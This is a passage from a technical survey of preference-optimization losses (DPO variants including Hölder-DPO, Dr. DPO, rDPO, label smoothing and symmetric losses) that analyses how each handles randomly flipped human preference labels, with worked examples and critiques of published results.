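GPT-4 compared the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dialogues with those of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the dialogues with each loss. SBA won 57.0 percent of comparisons and DPO 48.5 percent. SBA's responses were also more varied, with an entropy of 3.01 against 2.80. Other generalizations of DPO usually improved one measure and worsened the other. On summaries of Reddit posts, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, SBA won 61.0 percent of comparisons and DPO 47.0 percent.

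Every win rate in these two experiments is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is what 200 comparisons would produce. If that was the sample size, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The summarization result would then be fairly reliable and the dialogue result less so.

The third test used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own. Kim and colleagues applied their loss to SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The win rate, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 53.7 percent with SimPO alone to 55.9 percent with their loss. Plain DPO scored 48.2 percent, but most of the gap between that and 55.9 percent comes from SimPO.

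The shape of the loss seems to be only part of the explanation. At a given λ, SBA and the unscaled Basu loss differ only by a constant factor, yet the unscaled version won 51.0 percent on the dialogues, six points less than SBA. If both runs used the same λ, the difference must come from chance or the size of the gradient steps. A better learning rate for DPO might also close some of the gap between DPO and SBA.

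The main experiments show that a loss with exponential pull on contradicted pairs can do well on ordinary preference data, as the exponential loss did for Tang and colleagues. Because they include no test with flipped labels, they are not evidence that such a loss is robust to wrong labels.

### Hölder-DPO and the influence of a flipped pair

Hölder-DPO applies the power to the probability and is designed solely for robustness. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) introduced it in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. They assume that a share ε of the pairs, below one half, comes from a distribution of flipped pairs and the rest comes from a clean distribution.

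They use the influence function, a standard tool of robust statistics, to measure the harm done by flips. Let θ* be the model's parameters after training on clean data, and θ*(ε) the parameters after training on the mixture, where ε is the share of flipped pairs. The influence function is the size of the derivative of θ*(ε) at ε = 0, so a small share of flips moves the parameters by about ε times this amount. It equals the size of the average loss gradient on the flipped pairs divided by the curvature of the loss on the clean ones.

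Now let the flipped pairs become more strongly contradicted, so that their margins go to minus infinity. Under DPO the gradient weight approaches 1 and the influence settles at a constant. Under IPO it grows without limit. Under Hölder-DPO it is proportional to

p^γ · (1 − p)

where γ has the same role as α above. The extra factor p^γ takes the influence to zero, which is the redescending property. Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier variant of DPO has it.

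An influence function describes the effect of the first few flips in a clean dataset. Extending the theory to datasets in which 20 or 40 percent of labels are wrong requires another assumption, that the average of p^γ over flipped pairs is close to zero near the clean solution. This means that a good model must assign the flipped labels probabilities close to zero.

Random flips don't satisfy this assumption when many pairs are close. Suppose raters follow Bradley-Terry and response quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Sun and colleagues calculated that 67 percent of labels are correct in this case. With γ = 2 and a perfect model, p² averages about 0.46 for clean labels and 0.18 for flipped ones, which is not negligible. With a standard deviation of 3.2, fewer pairs are close and the averages are about 0.75 and 0.08, which fits the assumption much better.

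### The loss that Hölder-DPO actually trains

The density-power divergence contains an integral over all possible data, including both orders of every pair. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the recorded pairs alone, which they acknowledge is a coarse approximation. The loss per pair becomes

ℓ = −(1 + γ) · p^γ + γ · p^(1+γ)

and its gradient weight is γ(1 + γ) · p^γ(1 − p)². Compared with the density-power weight, the term for the opposite label is missing.

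That omission changes which probabilities the loss fits. For a pair on which a share q of labels favors A, the opposing pulls cancel where q = σ((2 − γ)m). At the default γ = 2, this gives q = ½ for every margin m, so the pulls cancel only if raters are evenly split. Any majority for A pushes the margin up without limit, and a 60–40 split ends up at the same extreme as a 99–1 split. With the missing term restored, the weight at γ = 2 would be 6p(1 − p)², which has the shape of the Brier score, and the loss would fit the vote share.

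At γ = 2 the weight is 6p²(1 − p)², which is 0.0019 for the contradicted and agreeing pairs and 0.375 for the ambiguous pair. The contradicted pair gets exactly the same weight as the agreeing pair and about 1/200 the weight of the ambiguous pair. Under every proper loss with a logistic link, it gets 55 times the weight of the agreeing pair.

Above γ = 2 the balance point becomes unstable. With γ = 4 and 70 percent of raters preferring A, training pushes a model further from the majority preference if its margin for A has fallen below about −0.42. A run that starts at a margin of zero would normally begin above that threshold, but training on other pairs could move the margin below it.

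### Estimating the flip rate

Hölder-DPO also estimates the flip rate ε without any clean data. If the loss ignores flipped pairs, the model fits only the clean part of the mixture, which has total weight 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a free scale factor ξ and solve for its best value. The estimate of ε is one minus that value.

The direct estimate of ξ, the sum of p^γ divided by the sum of p^(1+γ), can never be below 1, because a probability shrinks when raised to a higher power. Fujisawa and colleagues correct this by multiplying by the average probability:

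ξ = mean(p) · Σp^γ / Σp^(1+γ)

If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, this formula returns exactly the clean share. It can be wrong when probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a dataset has no flips, half its pairs are clear (p = 1), half are perfect ties (p = ½), and the model assigns exactly these probabilities. With γ = 2, the mean of p is 0.75 and the ratio of sums is 1.11, so ξ is 0.83 and the estimated flip rate is 17 percent. This happens because the formula responds to the spread of the model's probabilities, which can come from justified uncertainty about near-ties as well as from flips.

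In practice, the default loss pushes most margins to one extreme or the other, so the estimate is closer to a count of the labels that the trained model strongly contradicts. That count includes raters' slips, minority tastes and the model's own mistakes. The estimate also depends on γ. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in one dataset, the estimates ranged from 24 to 44 percent as they varied γ between 1 and 8.

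### Dr. DPO and its normalizer

Dr. DPO is a year older and has a similar effect. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average of the pairs' losses with

−β′ · log( mean of p^(1/β′) )

where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. The gradient weight of a pair is the logistic weight, 1 − p, multiplied by

w = p^(1/β′) / mean of p^(1/β′)

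A pair whose label the model finds improbable gets a small weight w. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs whose log-probabilities are −0.1 and −1.0, where the second pair is mislabeled. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2.0 and 0.0. At the default β′ = 1, they differ much less, at 1.42 and 0.58. As β′ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the loss approaches the DPO loss.

The "Dr." in Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying" and refers to distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the worst plausible reweighting of its data. Dr. DPO does the opposite by selecting the reweighting that makes the recorded labels most probable, subject to a penalty for moving away from equal weights. A worst-case reweighting would put extra weight on the contradicted pairs.

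At β′ = 1, minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing the average probability of the recorded labels, or minimizing absolute error. If the labels for a pair split 60–40, the loss is therefore lowest when the model is certain of the majority label, as with the default Hölder-DPO. The gradient weights on the reference pairs are 0.018, 0.25 and 0.018 before division by the normalizer.

These numbers fall towards zero as a pair becomes more contradicted, yet Fujisawa and colleagues claim to prove that Dr. DPO does not redescend. The discrepancy comes from the denominator of w, which is a mean of p^(1/β′). Wu and colleagues' loss takes this mean over the whole dataset. The proof begins with that version, but its theorem defines the mean over flipped pairs only. If all flipped pairs are equally contradicted, each one's p^(1/β′) is then divided by itself, so w equals 1 and Dr. DPO has the same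 constant influence as DPO.

The theorem uses the wrong denominator for an influence function, which is a derivative at ε = 0. The dataset contains no flipped pairs at that point, so the mean has to run over the clean ones. Flips change the denominator slightly, but this doesn't affect the influence because the change multiplies the average gradient on clean data, which is zero at the clean optimum. Suppose the average of p over clean pairs is 0.8 and β′ = 1. A flipped pair at −4 then has w = 0.022 instead of 1, and at −10 it has w = 0.00006. Its influence goes to zero, so Dr. DPO redescends by Fujisawa and colleagues' own definition. With β′ = 1/γ, the influence fades in proportion to p^γ, the same rate as in Hölder-DPO.

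During training, the mean is taken over a batch. In a batch of one pair, w is always 1 and the loss is plain DPO, but four pairs are enough to restore most of the effect. If the model agrees with three at +4 and contradicts one at −4, the contradicted pair gets w = 0.024.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues. With the original labels, Dr. DPO's margins ordered 66.2 percent of test pairs correctly, against 63.6 percent for DPO. When they flipped 40 percent of the training labels at random, accuracy fell to 58.8 percent for Dr. DPO and 55.2 percent for DPO. Dr. DPO kept its lead but lost about as much accuracy as DPO did. DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also fell, from 54.4 to 49.0 percent, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7 to 61.7 percent. Flipping labels at random shouldn't improve a model, so either these win rates vary by several points between runs or they partly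 measure something other than agreement with the clean labels.

### An α-divergence for image models

The same idea has reached image generation. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, and a version of DPO trains them on pairs of images. At the ICLR conference in 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues presented *α-DPO*, which replaces the divergence behind that loss. (An unrelated method for language models, *α-DPO* (2024), gives each pair its own target margin.)

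Li and colleagues argue that existing DPO objectives minimize the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything in the target distribution. A model trained this way learns to cover everything the labels support, including the mistakes. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) similarly finds that DPO for diffusion models approximately minimizes this divergence. The α-divergence instead lets the model concentrate on the main preferences in the data, and *α-DPO* adjusts the exponent during training based on the preferences it observes. Li and colleagues report better results than existing methods on synthetic and real noisy data.

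They also say that their loss bounds the influence of outliers. This is a weaker property than redescending, and the logistic loss already has it because its gradient weight is at most 1.

### Trusting the model over the label

Density-power losses, Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO all assume that when a confident model contradicts a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. With a 5 percent slip rate and a well-calibrated model, this holds at a margin of −4, where the label has a 74 percent chance of being a slip. But if the model is overconfident, and a careful rater would choose the response labelled as preferred 20 percent of the time rather than 1.8 percent, the chance of a slip drops to 17 percent. A loss that ignores such pairs then mostly discards correct labels. The default settings of Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO make this more likely because they drive the model towards certainty even where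 raters disagree.

When the rater is right and the model is wrong, these losses can take much longer than the logistic loss to correct the model. Suppose again that a pair's margin rises at a speed equal to its gradient weight and that no other pair affects it, with the losses scaled to give an ambiguous pair the same weight. Raising the margin from −4 to 0 then takes 5 units of time under the logistic loss, 17 under the Brier score, 31 under Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 and about 217 under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2. In a real model, similar pairs can correct the error sooner, provided that the model doesn't also contradict their labels. If the model has learned from most of the data that longer answers are better, it may confidently misjudge a whole group of prompts for which raters want short ones. The loss then gives little weight to all the correct labels in that group, as it would to outliers.

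## Losses that build in an error rate

Density-power losses and their relatives use the model's own margins to determine which labels to down-weight, and they need no estimate of how often raters err. A developer can instead pick a flip rate ε, assume that flips occur at random, and build ε into the loss. There are at least three ways to do this: the exact likelihood, label smoothing, and the unbiased correction. When the model contradicts a pair's label, the exact likelihood gives that pair almost no gradient, while label smoothing and the unbiased correction give it about as much as DPO does. Random flips also shrink the model's margins, which the likelihood and the correction undo but smoothing makes worse.

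### Flips in the likelihood

Random flips turn a vote share q into ε + (1 − 2ε)q. Under Bradley-Terry q is σ(m), so the probability of the recorded label is

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)

The negative logarithm of this probability is the exact loss for random flips. Statisticians have used the same construction since at least 1988, when Copas proposed a model for yes-or-no data in which a small number of responses are misrecorded. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) describes Copas's model as logistic regression with one constant probability of mislabeling.

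Christiano, Leike and colleagues also built in an error rate at the start of modern preference training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. Half of random answers are right, so this is a flip rate of 5 percent. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of making an error, which does not fall to zero however large the difference in reward.

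Bradley-Terry alone cannot express this assumption about slips. Christiano and colleagues say their adjustments helped in early experiments, but their published ablations do not remove this one. Those ablations also used synthetic labels that were never wrong, so they could hardly have shown a benefit from it.

The gradient weight of the exact likelihood is

g(m) = (1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / ( ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m) )

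The formula is easier to read through Bayes' rule, which turns the flip rate and the margin into a probability that this particular label is flipped. The loss then pulls towards the label in proportion to the chance that it is right, and away from it in proportion to the chance that it is wrong. With ε at 10 percent, the label on the contradicted pair (m = −4) has an 86 percent chance of being flipped. The pull towards it is 0.14 × 0.98 and the pull away is 0.86 × 0.02, which leaves a net weight of 0.12. On the ambiguous pair (m = 0), the chance of a flip is still 10 percent, and the net weight is 0.40.

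The exact likelihood redescends, meaning that its weight on a pair rises to a peak and then falls as the margin becomes more negative. The peak is at a margin of −1.10 when ε is 10 percent and at −2.30 when ε is 1 percent, because a developer who thinks slips are rare should keep trusting a surprising label at more negative margins. An advantage of ε over the exponents in the power losses is that it describes something a rater does. As with the power losses, a confidently wrong model learns slowly, and raising an isolated pair's margin from −4 to 0 takes about twice as long as under the logistic loss.

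### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a hard label with a soft one: it gives weight 1 − ε to the recorded order and ε to the reverse. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit its use in DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, who called it conservative DPO, or cDPO. Writing L(m) for the logistic loss, the smoothed loss is

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = L(m) + εm

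The simplification works because L(−m) = L(m) + m. The smoothed loss is therefore the logistic loss plus a small penalty on the margin, εm, and its gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the smoothed loss from the exact likelihood by Jensen's inequality. Because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact one. The two are equal at a margin of 0. At a margin of −4 the smoothed loss is 3.62 and the exact loss is 2.17, and at +4 they are 0.42 and 0.12. The gap is widest on confident pairs, so the choice of loss matters most there. At −4, where the model contradicts the label, smoothing still treats the label as 90 percent likely to be right, although the assumption behind it implies 14 percent.

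### The unbiased correction

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, took a different route. They looked for a replacement loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on the clean label. Call the replacement ℓ̃. A clean label survives with probability 1 − ε and flips with probability ε, which gives two conditions:

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(m) + εℓ̃(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(−m) + εℓ̃(m) = ℓ(−m)

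Solving them gives

ℓ̃(m) = ( (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε)

Their version lets each class have its own flip rate. A preference pair has no fixed classes, because swapping the responses swaps the label. One rate is therefore enough unless raters favor whichever response they see first.

Chowdhury and colleagues applied the correction to DPO and called the result robust DPO, or rDPO. For the logistic loss, it simplifies to L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), with gradient weight σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The added term lowers the loss as the margin grows, whereas the term added by label smoothing raises it. Because the added term is linear in m, the corrected loss has the same second derivative as the logistic loss and stays convex in the margin. Natarajan and colleagues show that the correction preserves convexity whenever a loss has the same second derivative for both labels, as the logistic and squared losses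 do. The hinge loss does not meet this condition, and its corrected version is not convex.

The correction pulls harder than DPO on every pair, including flipped ones, but the average pull still favors the correct label because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. At a margin of 0 with 10 percent flips, the average pull is 0.9 × 0.625 − 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as DPO would produce with clean labels.

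### One recorded vote share, three margins

Suppose that 70 percent of a large number of recorded labels favor response A, and that 10 percent of all labels were flipped at random. Before the flips, A's share must have been (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.75, which corresponds to a margin of log 3, or about 1.10.

| Loss (ε = 0.1) | g at −4 | g at 0 | g at +4 | Contradicted pull ÷ ambiguous pull | Margin fitted to a recorded share of 0.70 |
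|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| Correction (rDPO) | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 1.8 | 1.10 |

Smoothing ends up further from the clean answer than plain DPO does. It settles where σ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × 0.70 = 0.66, the same result as flipping another 10 percent of the labels and then running plain DPO. The shift is larger for clear pairs, where a true margin of 5 becomes 2.14 under DPO and 1.49 under smoothing. Smoothing also doesn't protect the model from a label it confidently contradicts, since that label's influence relative to the ambiguous pair's increases slightly.

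The exact likelihood and the correction reach the same margin because they share the link function ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m). This link lets them undo random flips, which no proper loss with the logistic link can do. In the comparison of A, B and C, margins of 3, 3 and 6 now fit all three flipped vote shares exactly, whereas no set of rewards could match them under the logistic loss.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the exact likelihood, its upper bound, and an unbiased correction as one family of losses. Chowdhury and colleagues reject both the likelihood and smoothing because neither equals the clean DPO loss on average. That is true, but it is a problem only for smoothing, since the likelihood still has its minimum in the right place, which is what a developer wants. The better arguments for the correction are that it is convex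 and that it does not disregard contradicted pairs.

### What the correction costs

The correction is right on average, but it makes the gradient from each label noisier. Under the logistic loss, switching one label from A to B changes the gradient on that pair by 1, whatever the margin. At a flip rate ε of 10 percent, the change is 1 − 2ε = 0.8 under smoothing and 1/(1 − 2ε) = 1.25 under the correction. At a flip rate of 40 percent, the change under the correction would be 5.

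A worse problem appears when the recorded vote share exceeds 1 − ε. If the error rate ε is 10 percent, a recorded share of 0.95 implies a clean share of 1.06, which is impossible, and the fitted margin grows without limit. Random flips can't produce such a share in unlimited data, but small samples of labels are often unanimous, and a sample with only one label always is.

Plain DPO and the exact likelihood also have no finite best margin for a unanimous pair, but their gradient weights shrink toward zero as the margin grows, while the correction's never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 here. If an isolated pair's margin rises at a speed equal to its gradient weight, going from 4 to 10 takes about 22,000 units of time under DPO, 25,000 under the exact likelihood and 47 under the correction. Other pairs and early stopping limit the margins in a real run, but a loss with a constant reward for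 margin will still train a language model to make rejected responses less likely long after it has learned which response is better.

### The error bound for rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained parameters lie from the ideal ones. In the simplest case, the distance is at most of order

1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of pairs, and γ is the lowest slope of the logistic curve over the margins that the assumptions allow. Flips therefore multiply the bound for clean labels by 1/(1 − 2ε). To get the same guarantee, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 percent, 6.3 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent.

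The factor is believable because flips shrink the difference between any two vote shares by 1 − 2ε, and the correction must reverse this. The rest of the bound needs more caution because it assumes that raters follow Bradley-Terry, that flips are random at a known rate below one half, and that the model's scores and their derivatives are bounded. The simple form above also requires a model that is linear in fixed features, as when only the last layer of a network is trained, and pairs that vary along every feature. For a full neural network, the bound has another term that does not shrink with more data.

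Chowdhury and colleagues again need the linear model to turn the distance into a guarantee about reward, and they need a reference model whose responses cover the feature space. The constant in the bound can also be very large, because 1/γ is about 22,000 if the assumptions allow margins up to 10. The theorem is best read as showing how the error bound grows with ε, since it does not predict how well rDPO will do on a given dataset. In their experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO did better than DPO and cDPO.

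### Where the flip rate could come from

These losses all assume that the error rate ε is known. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck for using corrections in practice, because estimating error rates takes extra assumptions, clean labels, or redundant noisy labels.

Preference labels alone provide very little information about the error rate ε. A recorded share of 0.70 could come from a 70–30 split with no flips, a 75–25 split with 10 percent flips, or unanimous raters with 30 percent flips. Separating these cases requires assuming a shape for the link function and finding the level at which recorded agreement stops rising on the clearest pairs, so the estimate of ε will be wrong if the assumed shape is wrong.

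Most developers would probably tune ε on held-out labels, as Natarajan and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues do. Noise in those labels is tolerable, because random flips lower every model's measured accuracy without changing the order of the models. But accuracy is a weak guide to ε, because it depends only on the sign of each margin, and ε mainly changes the size. On Anthropic's dialogues, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent and got the best accuracy at 10, the lowest they tried. The best rate may therefore be lower still, and it need not equal the raters' actual error rate.

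Disagreement between raters is a bad source for the error rate because it includes near-ties, which Bradley-Terry already accounts for. *ROPO* (2024) counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise and cites levels of 20 to 40 percent, so putting such a figure into the correction counts near-ties twice. Suppose raters never make mistakes but split 75–25 on every pair. Two raters then agree 62.5 percent of the time. A developer who attributes all the disagreement to flipped labels will calculate a flip rate of 25 percent, and the correction will turn every 75–25 split into unanimity, with an infinite margin.

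The more reliable methods cost money. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) notes that many fields adjust for mislabeling with validation data, in which the true answer is known. For preferences, a developer could mix in pairs with an undisputed answer, such as Canberra against Sydney as the capital of Australia. With 500 such pairs and a slip rate of 5 percent, the standard error of the estimated rate is about one percentage point. This measures only slips on easy pairs. Another option is to have each pair labeled more than once. Quinino (2019) argues that methods for misclassified data can go seriously wrong when each item is evaluated only once. But even if the same rater repeats each comparison, near-ties will look like slips.

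Smoothing and the rDPO correction move margins in opposite directions, but software makes this difference easy to overlook. In TRL, a library for training language models, the rDPO loss takes its flip probability from a setting called "label_smoothing", according to the *DPO Trainer* documentation.

### When the rate is wrong or uneven

Overestimating ε is more dangerous than underestimating it. With the same recorded share of 0.70 and a true flip rate of 10 percent, the correct margin is 1.10. Assuming a flip rate of 5 percent gives 0.96, which is still closer to correct than DPO's 0.85, but assuming 20 percent gives 1.61. Under the 20 percent assumption, every pair with a clean share above 87.5 percent (a true margin above 1.95) also has no finite best margin.

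An ε that is right on average can fail in the same way. Suppose two groups of pairs both have a clean share of 95 percent, and so a true margin of 2.94. Raters make no slips in one group and flip 20 percent of labels in the other, and the developer sets ε to the average, 10 percent. In the first group the recorded share is 0.95, above the limit of 0.90, so the margin grows without bound. In the second it is 0.77, and the correction fits a margin of 1.64. DPO would have fitted 2.94 and 1.21. The correction is therefore more accurate than DPO for the noisy group but far less accurate for the clean one, and it makes equally good responses look more different than DPO does. The exact likelihood has the same optimum, though its margins take far longer to diverge.

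In *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, the economists Meyer and Mittag (2014) linked survey answers to administrative records, so they knew which answers were wrong. When errors depended on the respondent's characteristics, estimators that assumed they did not made the bias worse in every case the economists examined. The survey answers were about facts rather than preferences, but the same algebra applies to preference labels. When rating errors depend on the pair being compared, the error rate in the loss should too.

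### Smoothing as a cap on confidence

The best argument for smoothing is that it stops reward margins from growing without limit, which has little to do with flipped labels. *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO's implicit rewards tend to overfit and grow towards infinite magnitude, sometimes driving even the preferred responses' probability to zero. Smoothing gives every label a finite target margin m, where σ(m) = 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1 the target is 2.20, and the loss pulls larger margins back towards it, much as IPO does with margins above ½. A memorized wrong label therefore still does harm, but its margin settles at 2.20 in the wrong direction instead of continuing to grow.

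Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, give a second argument for smoothing, based on the noise in single labels. If raters split 75–25, one label is a poor estimate of the average gradient, and smoothing adds some bias but reduces the variance. They find that squared error is lowest when the amount of smoothing for a pair with vote share q is 2q(1 − q). This is 0.375 for a 75–25 split, 0.18 for a 90–10 split and zero for a unanimous pair. In the 75–25 case, it halves the typical error. In simulated logistic regressions with 50 to 1,000 training examples, smoothing each label according to its true vote share lowered the average test loss. A developer doesn't know those shares, and averaging over many pairs removes variance anyway but leaves the bias. So the argument is strongest where data are scarce, and it favors smoothing that varies by pair over a single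 ε.

A developer who uses ε to cap the margin should choose it based on the largest margin that seems reasonable, not on an estimate of how often raters make mistakes. A cap of 3 requires an ε of about 4.7 percent, and a cap of 5 requires 0.7 percent. The lower cap protects better against memorized mistakes, but it limits how far the model can separate a good response from an excellent one when raters are unanimous.

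## Symmetric losses, which keep the ranking and give up the probabilities

The exact likelihood and the rDPO correction both need the flip rate ε, which is hard to estimate from preference labels. Symmetric losses do not need it. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K for every margin m. Random flips then do not change which model has the lowest expected loss, but the model no longer learns how strongly raters prefer one response to another.

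### Why random flips cancel

Suppose a share ε of labels flips at random. If a pair's clean label gives a margin of m, its expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

If each label is flipped with probability ε, the average symmetric loss is 1 − 2ε times its value on clean data, plus a constant. As long as ε is below one half, the model with the lower average loss on clean data also has the lower average loss on flipped data, however limited the models are. The average gradient keeps its direction but shrinks by the same factor. With 40 percent of labels flipped, it is a fifth as large, while the randomness from individual labels remains, so a developer still needs more data.

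Conversely, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that only symmetric losses preserve the order of all models in this way, if the comparison includes models that score at random.

Differentiating the condition gives g(m) = g(−m), so a contradicted pair gets the same weight as an agreeing pair with an equally large margin. Three symmetric losses are common:

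| Loss | ℓ(m) | g at −4 | g at 0 | g at +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Ramp | ½ − m/2, limited to between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sigmoid loss is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label. Two methods from the power-divergence family are also symmetric at their default settings. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss, and Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 has the loss −3p² + 2p³, whose values at p and 1 − p always sum to −1.

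Symmetry also helps with pairs that have no right answer. Suppose an automatic checker sorts solutions to math problems into a "correct" pool and an "incorrect" pool, and a developer pairs one from each. If 90 percent of the first pool and 20 percent of the second are really correct, then 72 percent of pairs rank a correct solution above an incorrect one, 2 percent do the reverse, and 26 percent contain two correct or two incorrect solutions. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) contains a theorem that covers this case. Under a symmetric loss, the 26 percent contribute only a constant, and the total is 0.7 times the clean loss plus a constant. This result requires that the checker's mistakes not depend on what the solutions look like.

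### How random flips can defeat a convex loss

If a model can give every pair its own margin, random flips leave the ranking intact under the logistic loss too, because they never turn a majority into a minority. Models without that flexibility have no such guarantee. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate their earlier theorem about "convex potentials", which are smooth convex losses that never rise with the margin, slope downwards at a margin of zero, and approach zero for large margins. The logistic and exponential losses are both examples. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and ½, there is a dataset that a linear model could classify perfectly, but on which a linear model trained to minimize the loss on the randomly flipped labels does no better than guessing.

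An example with the same structure shows how this happens. Let the reward be a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and let the chosen response always be the more accurate one:

- In a quarter of pairs, it is 20 points more accurate and equally long.
- In another quarter, it is 1 point more accurate and 5 points longer.
- In the remaining half, it is 1 point more accurate and 1 point shorter.

A reward based on accuracy alone orders every pair correctly. But with 10 percent random flips and unlimited data, the logistic loss gives accuracy a weight of 0.146 and length a weight of 0.177. The margins for the three groups are 2.92, 1.03 and −0.03, so the model misorders the third group, which contains half of the pairs. Flipped labels in the first group penalize large margins, which keeps the accuracy weight low. The model then relies on length to fit the second group, and this makes the third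 group's margin negative.

The theorem doesn't apply to the unhinged loss because that loss has no lower bound. According to van Rooyen and colleagues, it is the only symmetric convex loss, apart from rescaled and shifted versions. Every comparison counts equally in its gradient, so the fitted weights are proportional to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. In the example, this difference is 5.75 for accuracy and 0.75 for length. Flips shrink both numbers to 80 percent of their original values, and the model orders all three groups correctly with or without flips. Van Rooyen and colleagues also ran a simulation on Long and Servedio's dataset with 40 percent of labels flipped. The average error rate was 42 percent for the hinge loss and zero for the unhinged loss.

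That robustness means only that flips do no additional damage. Long and Servedio constructed another dataset on which the unhinged loss gets half the cases wrong even without flips. The same problem appears here if the chosen responses are 20 points longer in the second group and 2 points shorter in the third. The average difference becomes 5.75 for accuracy and 4 for length, which gives the third group a negative margin. The unhinged loss rewards increasing the margin on an easy pair as much as correcting a misordered one. Squared error on margins has a similar problem. In the original example, it produces the same ranking at every flip rate, and that ranking is wrong for half of the pairs.

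These are worst cases for models with two features, and a language model is far more flexible. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that strong regularization makes smooth convex potentials behave like the unhinged loss, since only the slope at zero matters when margins are small. DPO starts with margins of zero, so a short run probably has some of the same robustness.

### Between log loss and absolute error

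Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the logistic and sigmoid losses. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) introduced it for image classifiers in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. For a preference pair it is

ℓ = (1 − p^s)/s

where s lies between 0 and 1. As s approaches 0 this becomes the logistic loss, and at s = 1 it is the sigmoid loss. The gradient weight is p^s(1 − p). With s = 0.7, one of the values they tested, the weights on the reference pairs are 0.06, 0.31 and 0.02.

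The opposing pulls cancel where q = σ((1 − s)m), so the fitted margin is the logistic loss's margin divided by 1 − s. At s = 0.7, a vote share of 70 percent gives a margin of 2.8, compared with 0.85 under the logistic loss. The margin overstates the majority more as the loss gets closer to symmetric.

Zhang and Sabuncu argued for a compromise because absolute error trained slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, it never exceeded 38.3 percent test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while log loss reached 39.9 percent after seven. This is weak evidence against using the sigmoid loss for preferences. The sigmoid loss's gradient is p times that of log loss, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. An untrained classifier with 100 categories starts with p at about 1 percent, but DPO starts at 50 percent, so the sigmoid loss only halves the initial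 gradient.

Recent papers on such losses include *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026).

### SymPO and one-sided errors

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply a symmetric loss to the DPO margin and call the method SymPO. They also allow the error rate to depend on whether the first-listed or second-listed response is better.

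They argue that swapping two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference, which leaves the loss unchanged, so one can imagine swapping half of the pairs at random. The two error rates then merge into a single flip rate, equal to their average weighted by how often each case occurs. In their example, the first response is better in 80 percent of pairs, and raters make no errors in those pairs but err in half of the others, so the combined rate is 10 percent.

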